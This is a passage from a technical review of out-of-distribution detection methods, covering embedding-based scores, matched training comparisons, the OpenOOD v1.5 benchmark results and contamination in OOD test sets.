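Mahalanobis distance was the best of the classifier's scores on the first three alterations, but SITN beat it on all five. On the high-pass filter, Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance at every strength and in both hospital datasets, with AUROCs from 0.35 down to 0.15.

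Detection seems to fail for different reasons with the two filters. The AUROC of 0.285 for recordings missing slow waves means that the embeddings carry information about the loss, since flagging low distances instead of high ones would give 0.715. These recordings evidently lie closer to the class means than ordinary ones do, perhaps because a weaker signal activates the network less. With the low-pass filter, the AUROC was near 0.5 at every strength, as expected if the encoder had discarded the fast waves. A probe could have confirmed this, but Bomatter and Gouk didn't train one. SITN avoids the risk of discarding information because its model reversibly converts each recording into noise with the same number of values.

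Likelihood from the same generative model failed badly at detecting low-pass filtering because the model assigned higher density to smoother recordings, just as image models do to simple pictures. Detection therefore requires a suitable score as well as the retained information.

In this case the alarms were useful. On an equal mix of ordinary recordings and recordings at the wrong sampling rate, the classifier's accuracy was 67.5%, against 80.5% on ordinary ones alone, which implies about 54.5% on the altered half. Rejecting inputs by SITN restored accuracy to 80.7% on the accepted recordings, but only half were accepted. Rejecting the least confident 11% by softmax raised it only to 69.3%. On ordinary recordings alone, softmax rejection raised accuracy to 83.8%, while SITN hardly changed it. Using both gave 84.1% on the mixed set. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise argues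 for evaluating OOD detection and the prediction of a classifier's errors together, and proposes metrics that combine them.

In the other study, *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) tried to find driving clips worth human review, such as those with unexpected manoeuvres. They took a frozen video encoder, V-JEPA 2, trained a small network to predict a clip's embedding from a partly masked version, and used the prediction error as the novelty score. They report *average precision*, which measures how many of the top-ranked clips are relevant. For a random ranking, average precision is about equal to the share of relevant clips in the set.

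When most of the relevant clips came from different datasets than the routine ones, the novelty score reached 0.89, against 0.50 for chance. When all clips came from one dataset, nuScenes, it fell to 0.29, against 0.24 for chance, and nearest neighbours reached 0.30. The novelty score was separating clips by dataset, with an AUROC of 0.965. A probe trained with labels reached 0.50 on the nuScenes clips, so the embeddings contained information about which clips were relevant.

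The single-dataset test has only 83 clips, of which 20 are relevant, so chance alone can move an AUROC by about 0.07. On a larger pool of 437 clips, the novelty score and nearest neighbours had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64, clearly above chance and close to the probe's 0.66. The probe did better at the top of the ranking, where seven of its first ten clips were relevant, against two for each of the other methods. "Near chance" is therefore fair if a reviewer watches only a few clips, but it slightly understates how well the two methods rank the whole pool. A clip can also be worth reviewing without being unlike the training data, since a jaywalker, for example, may be both important and common.

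### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have the same cause. A score on embeddings measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, while softmax confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues believe no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

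Detection can also fail when the embedding keeps a difference, because the detector has no information about which directions matter. When they restricted Mahalanobis distance to the principal components that worked best for a given OOD set, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average, but those components made detection worse on other OOD sets. Both this problem and the loss of information shrank slowly as encoder size increased. With the largest DINOv2 encoder, the probe's error was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes chosen to resemble ImageNet photographs in style.

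A one-dimensional example illustrates their objection to density. In-distribution values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Flagging low density under the correct model gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it also flags large negative values, which are rarely OOD. A wrong model with its mean far below 0 assigns lower density to larger values, so it ranks inputs from smallest to largest and reaches 0.921. They found a similar effect in ResNet-50 embeddings, where gradually replacing the fitted class covariance with the identity matrix made the density model worse but improved detection.

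The argument is right that a designer cannot learn from any fit to the training data where unfamiliar inputs will fall. However, no real detector could match the probe, because the probe has seen the OOD data. Part of the gap arises because a detector is built without knowing which OOD inputs it will face, whatever question it is meant to answer. The airplane, cat and truck classifier is also an extreme case, since three classes require very few features. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes as a useful, if incomplete, remedy.

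Garov and Chaudhuri, whose theory appeared a few months earlier, are more hopeful. They suggest that the gap between sources that makes detection learnable may exist among the embeddings of a suitably trained network. Whether it does depends on the encoder, and it plainly didn't exist for the cats and dogs.

Balachandran (2026) offers a partial reply in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, arguing that some severe failures come from faulty tests. One detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, but its training data had included the memos, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 0.911. Plain Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings reached 0.937 on memos, and between 0.86 and 0.91 on three other document types held out in the same way. Detectors with these scores are useful, even if they measure the wrong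 property.

The rest of the paper supports Li and colleagues. The detector under test measured how an embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier with labels could detect OOD inputs from these measurements with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026) is a benchmark built from images in ImageNet's own validation set. With thresholds that accept 95% of in-distribution images, every supervised encoder and score it tested accepted most of the OOD images, and larger encoders or better scores made little difference. For four of the eight models trained on images and text, the best detector was the only one that also compared individual patches of the image, which suggests that a single embedding of the whole image loses some of the information needed for detection. Pavuluri and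 colleagues suspect the same weakness in their driving detector, which averages a whole clip into one vector and may hide a brief event in a corner of the frame.

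## Whether imposing a distribution beats fitting one

A low-density score can fail even when an encoder's embeddings are exactly Gaussian, and a fitted score can work well on embeddings with no simple shape. So we can't tell from theory whether a distributional loss is worth adding to training, but we could find out by training two encoders, one with the loss and one without, using the same architecture, data, number of steps and tuning effort. We would then score both in the same way on OOD data not used for tuning.

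Using the same score for both encoders isolates the effect of the loss, but it can be unfair. A norm test, for example, suits an encoder trained to have Gaussian norms but may be useless on any other. A second comparison should therefore give each encoder whichever score works best for it on separate validation data. This measures what a user would gain from the loss.

Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of $0.01\times\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 0.006. A gain of 0.005 would be smaller than that standard error, and so only weak evidence of a real improvement.

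### Removing a Gaussian penalty

Ray (2026), in *Beyond a Single Signal*, removed a Gaussian penalty and kept everything else the same. The detector, SPECTRE-G2, includes five small classifiers whose training adds this penalty on the embeddings:

$$\|\hat\mu\|^2+\|\hat\sigma^2-\mathbf 1\|^2 .$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ contain the mean and variance of each embedding entry over a training batch. The penalty is much weaker than SIGReg because it ignores correlations between entries and the shape of each entry's distribution. If every entry were a copy of the same standard normal number, the penalty would be close to zero, even though the embeddings would all lie on a line.

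The experiment used synthetic data with six variables linked by known equations, and altered the equations to make four kinds of anomaly. Averaged over the test sets and five seeds, AUROC was 0.5975 with the penalty and 0.0012 lower without it. Ray reports the variation between seeds for each anomaly. If the errors on the four anomalies are independent, that variation alone could produce a difference of about 0.0017. The average also includes a test set of ordinary data, on which any detector should score about 0.5, and this slightly dilutes any effect.

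A stronger penalty seemed to help with one anomaly, in which a linear relation between two variables became quadratic. AUROC rose from 0.6606 to 0.6676. (Ray's main results give 0.6772 for the same detector and anomaly.) The gain could easily be chance, since the standard deviation between seeds was 0.011 on this anomaly. Ray also adopted the stronger penalty after seeing that it helped there. Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary classifier scored higher, at 0.685.

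This is weak evidence against Gaussian targets in general, because the detector can succeed without them. It computes nine scores on these data and uses only the best one or two, chosen with artificial outliers. Four of the nine don't involve the penalised classifiers, so removing the penalty may leave the chosen scores unchanged. A more direct test would use only the Gaussian density score, with and without the penalty. Ray tried that score alone, but only with the penalty, and it did worse than a Mahalanobis distance on the raw inputs, which reached 0.580.

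### Other matched comparisons

Several studies changed how they trained the encoder but kept the same OOD score. The table lists their AUROCs, including those that show no gain.

| Structure added in training | Study | OOD test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior on an autoencoder | Ascarate and colleagues | Unusual Mars terrain | 0.681 | 0.664 |
| Contrastive loss on a classifier | Winkens and colleagues | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.639 | 0.721 |
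| Dispersion between class prototypes | Ming and colleagues | CIFAR-100 → five sets | 0.857 | 0.877 |
| CIDER instead of supervised contrastive training | Burapacheep and Li | ImageNet → NINCO | 0.842 | 0.824 |
| Hyperbolic class prototypes | Kasarla and colleagues | CIFAR-100 → all sets | 0.833 | 0.895 |
| Hyperbolic class prototypes | Kasarla and colleagues | CIFAR-100 → near-OOD only | 0.785 | 0.785 |

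The Gaussian prior did not help. Structure based on classes or on contrast between images helped on CIFAR-100, except on its near-OOD sets in the hyperbolic experiment. It did not help on ImageNet.

Even the gains might not come from imposing a known distribution. A contrastive loss also makes the encoder keep details that a classifier could ignore, and these details might improve detection whatever distribution the embeddings had. Separating the two effects would require a loss that keeps the same information without pushing the embeddings towards a target distribution.

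The closest comparison for SIGReg used a different task, so it doesn't measure OOD detection. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) trained encoders on satellite orbits to predict which close approaches would need an emergency report. Encoders trained with SIGReg generally avoided collapse. Those that took their training targets from a slowly updated copy of themselves sometimes collapsed, but one of them made the most accurate predictions.

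### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark

Few matched experiments exist, but benchmarks compare many methods under one protocol. In the largest, OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods. For each method, they trained a ResNet-18 three times, for 100 epochs each, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200. For ImageNet-1k, they used a ResNet-50 and a single run.

The near-OOD sets are meant to differ from the training data in content more than in appearance. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, and each serves as a near-OOD set for the other. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene photographs that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They left out two popular test sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because visible artefacts from the resizing make them trivial to detect.

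The table compares post-hoc scores on an ordinary classifier with two methods that use structure in the embeddings during training. CIDER trains each class to form a compact cluster on the sphere. VOS fits Gaussians to the classes during training and teaches the network to recognise artificial outliers drawn from the edges of those Gaussians. Each cell gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC, except in the last column, which gives classification accuracy on the three datasets in order.

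| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 | 95.1, 86.4, 76.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 | 95.1, 86.4, 76.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.826 / 0.881 | 0.770 / 0.864 | 95.1, 86.4, 76.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 | 95.1, 86.4, 76.2 |
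| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 | 95.1, 86.4, 76.2 |
| CIDER | 0.907 / 0.947 | 0.806 / 0.907 | 0.690 / 0.922 | – |
| VOS | 0.877 / 0.908 | 0.825 / 0.910 | – | 94.3, 86.2, – |

CIDER has no accuracy figures because it trains the encoder without a final classification layer, and its published code doesn't include a way to measure accuracy. Zhang and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to run VOS on ImageNet-1k.

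CIDER also scores inputs by nearest neighbours, so the fairest comparison is with that row. CIDER did better on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k. It did worse on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200 and on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1k, and the two were practically equal on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. It also did worse on near-OOD data for ImageNet-200, but by no more than the standard error from three runs. The comparison is still imperfect because Zhang and colleagues used each method's official settings where they could, and these may differ in more than the loss.

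On CIFAR-100, CIDER reached 0.731 on near-OOD data and 0.805 on far-OOD data, while the relative Mahalanobis score on an ordinary classifier reached 0.802 and 0.829. Ming and colleagues had found that CIDER gave a large improvement on the same training data, but they compared it with supervised contrastive training and used mostly far-OOD test sets.

Changing the score made a much bigger difference than CIDER did. On ImageNet-1k, switching from the plain to the relative Mahalanobis score raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.554 to 0.770 without retraining. Comparing a new training method only with the plain Mahalanobis score would therefore greatly overstate the method's benefit.

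Training can still help. NPOS, which also synthesises outliers during training but doesn't assume Gaussian classes, reached an AUROC of 0.945 on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200, above nearest neighbours and ASH. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm did better than every method in the table, with 0.923 on near-OOD data and 0.967 on far-OOD data, but it doesn't give the embeddings a target distribution. AugMix, which wasn't designed for OOD detection, trains on mixtures of randomly distorted copies of each image. On ImageNet-1k, it raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 0.782 to 0.822 and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%.

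Training on real outliers gave the largest near-OOD improvement on CIFAR-100. *Outlier exposure*, which trains the network on images from 597 other classes as examples of unfamiliar data, raised near-OOD AUROC to 0.883, from 0.803 for softmax confidence. Those classes don't overlap with the test classes, but their images come from ImageNet, as do the Tiny ImageNet images in the near-OOD test, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the style of the test images.

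### How the encoder changes the ranking of scores

OpenOOD v1.5 mostly uses one network per dataset. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) varies the network and its training to see which scores still perform well. It compares 22 scores on a convolutional network, VGG-13, trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer, using four training datasets, three training methods and five seeds.

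None of the three training methods imposes a distribution on the embeddings, so the study tests whether one fitted score can suit all encoders. If it can, controlling the shape of the embeddings would be less useful.

The main metric was the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). It measures how often the detector accepts an OOD input, averaged over all the shares of inputs it could accept. If OOD inputs make up a share $\pi$ of the test data and the in-distribution images are all correctly classified, as in this study, then

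$$\text{AUGRC}=\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})+\tfrac12\pi^2 .$$

On any single test set, AUGRC therefore ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then ranked the scores across test sets and used a statistical test to identify the top-ranked scores that didn't differ significantly from one another. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by image similarity, measured with CLIP, a separate network trained on images and text.

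For VGG-13, the best scores on near-OOD data were the classifier's largest raw output and the energy score, a smooth version of it. Scores based on the embeddings, such as the angle to the nearest class mean and the distance to the boundary between classes, did best on far-OOD data. For the fine-tuned transformer, no family of scores led on near-OOD data, and the best scores on more distant data mostly measured the error in reconstructing a new embedding from a few main directions of the training embeddings.

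How well Mahalanobis++ performs depends on both the network and the dataset. It beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons using VGG-13 and in 61% using the transformer. It rarely reached the top group on the four smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it was the best score more often than any other, in 34% of cases.

Scores based on class means did well when neural collapse was strong, and scores based on reconstruction did better when it was weak. Collapse was strong in VGG-13, where the class means nearly lined up with the classifier's weights (average mismatch of 0.03 to 0.13, depending on the dataset), and weak in the transformer (0.85 to 1.27). Harun and colleagues, whom Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite, controlled collapse during training and found that more of it improved detection. That is some evidence for imposing class clusters, although the CenterLoss penalty, which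 also tightens them, had made detection worse.

If the best score depends on the shape of the embeddings, a designer can measure that shape after training and choose a score to suit it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model that predicts a shortlist of good scores from eight measurements of collapse, without any OOD data for the new encoder. They built the model on VGG-13, tested it on ResNet-18, and recorded how far the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22 scores.

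| Choice of score for ResNet-18 | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score for every encoder | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The figures are average shortfalls in AUGRC, so lower is better. The reported improvement of 55% to 80% over the best single score is misleading, because each shortlist contains about eight scores and the comparison uses whichever turns out best. A random shortlist has the same advantage and achieves much of the same improvement. The prediction does improve on random selection, but the user still has to pick one score from the eight. The method also failed to carry over to transformers and to 47 ImageNet models, where random shortlists did about as well.

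A broader study by Krumpl and colleagues, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also summarise, kept the architecture fixed and compared 21 detectors on ResNet-50 networks trained with 56 different recipes. No detector was best for all of them, so someone fitting a distribution after training can't know in advance which fit will work. Imposing a distribution would solve this problem only if the same score worked reliably across architectures and datasets, and CIDER's mixed results in OpenOOD v1.5 suggest that it doesn't.

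### One encoder, several scores

Two studies from 2026 show how much results can change even when the encoder stays the same. In *jBOT*, Tsoi and Rankin (2026) trained an encoder on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that come from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The training data contained only jets from quarks and gluons. The detector had to flag jets from W bosons, Z bosons and top quarks. The table gives AUROC for four scores on the same frozen embeddings, which were scaled to length 1.

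| Score | W bosons | Z bosons | Top quarks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.807 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| Angle to nearest neighbours | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.827 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.743 | 0.782 | 0.862 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.816 |

Nearest neighbours scored 0.064 higher than Mahalanobis distance on W bosons but 0.026 lower on top quarks. Both gaps are larger than the 0.02 that the dispersion loss added on CIFAR-100. A study that tested a new training loss with one score and one kind of anomaly could therefore conclude either that the loss helps or that it doesn't, depending on the score it used.

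The encoder's training included a weak penalty that spreads embeddings over the sphere by pushing each one away from its nearest neighbour. Tsoi and Rankin didn't train a version without it, so the results don't show whether the spreading helped.

Grosvenor and colleagues also found that performance depended on the score, using operating data for a small nuclear reactor. They trained an encoder on normal readings and then added artificial faults, including shifted temperature sensors and oscillating power. Of four scores from the same encoder, the distance to nearest neighbours best balanced catching faults against avoiding false alarms. The other three measured how far the embedding had drifted or how badly the model predicted upcoming embeddings. They call the experiment a sanity check, and it covers only faults they injected. They reasonably conclude that the choice of score, reference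 data and threshold is part of the method and needs as much care as the encoder.

### OOD images that contain familiar objects

Even a well-matched experiment can mislead if some of its OOD images show in-distribution classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) looked through 400 random images from each popular OOD dataset for ImageNet-1k and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes.

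| OOD test set | Images with an ImageNet-1k object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the class names. Places includes hayfields, for example, and hay is an ImageNet class. In other cases, an image happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra among the striped textures.

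Suppose a share $p$ of the OOD images are really in-distribution and receive the same scores as ordinary images. The measured AUROC is then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=(1-p)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}}+\tfrac12\,p .$$

On SSB-hard, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score only 0.73, and one with 0.80 would score 0.68. Even a perfect detector would score only 0.79, with an FPR95 of about 40%. The contamination shrinks any real difference between two methods by over 40%.

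This affects the OpenOOD v1.5 results because SSB-hard is one of the benchmark's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. The other, NINCO, is clean, so under the same assumption the highest possible near-OOD average is about 0.90. The assumption isn't exact, since the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.95 for the far-OOD sets, but ASH scored 0.957 on them. This is probably because images in which the familiar object is small or partly hidden look somewhat more unusual than ordinary photographs.

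Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and accepted the image. The weaker ResNet-50 missed them, misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and rejected the image. The usual evaluation counts this as a success for the weaker network.

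Contamination in the test sets may worsen results for embedding-based scores more than for others. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 33 percentage points with Mahalanobis distance and by 26 with softmax confidence. On Places, the drops were 26 and 20 points. Older comparisons on these sets therefore probably underrate Mahalanobis distance, at least for this encoder.

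They built NINCO to avoid the problem, checking every one of its 5,879 images by eye. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* instead uses mistakes in ImageNet itself. Annotators examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project hadn't assigned to any ImageNet class, and found 655 that clearly show something else, such as a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. The new set is much harder than NINCO. For one strong encoder, using whichever score worked best on each set, FPR95 was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

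One possible reason is that OOD images from other collections also differ in style, which makes them easier to detect, whereas the mislabelled images went through the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet. But that process also selected them for difficulty, because the original annotators had mistaken them for ImageNet classes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from style. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were best for six of the eight supervised encoders, so fitting Gaussians afterwards remains competitive on this harder test. Even the best combination, however, accepted 64% of the OOD images.

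### Easy tests, tuning and pretraining

Many papers still test on pairs of datasets that are so easy to tell apart that they can't show which good methods are better. Sehwag and colleagues separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers almost perfectly with or without labels, so a better training loss could hardly improve the result on that pair. Artefacts can also make a test easy. Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized version of LSUN, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include it, so some of their rankings may partly reflect how well each score detects resizing.

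Tuning on the test data inflates results less visibly. Tsoi and Rankin trained ten encoders and reported the best one, and they chose the number of neighbours and mixture components by performance on the same anomalies they used for testing. If the results of the ten runs were normally distributed, the best would lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Selecting the best encoder doesn't matter much when comparing four scores on it, but would matter a great deal when comparing it with another encoder trained only once.

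OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate tuning images whose classes don't appear in the test, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The tuning images come from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet, and some of the test images come from the same collections. Methods with adjustable settings can therefore adapt to the style of those test images, an advantage that a score without settings doesn't have.

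Pretraining causes the most serious difficulty in judging whether imposing a distribution beats fitting one. The 980 classes of SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1k. The ViT, ConvNeXt and SwinV2 encoders in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* were all trained to classify ImageNet-21K before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes, so SSB-hard contains categories they had already learned from labels. NINCO is less affected, since only one of its 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K, and more than half come from a collection of species chosen because ImageNet-21K lacks them.

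Pretraining also gives an encoder an advantage unrelated to the detection method. If Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3 beats an encoder trained on ImageNet-1k with a Gaussian target, that may be because DINOv3 was trained on over a thousand times as many images. Fine-tuning two copies of the same pretrained encoder, one with the distributional loss and one without, would remove this difference.
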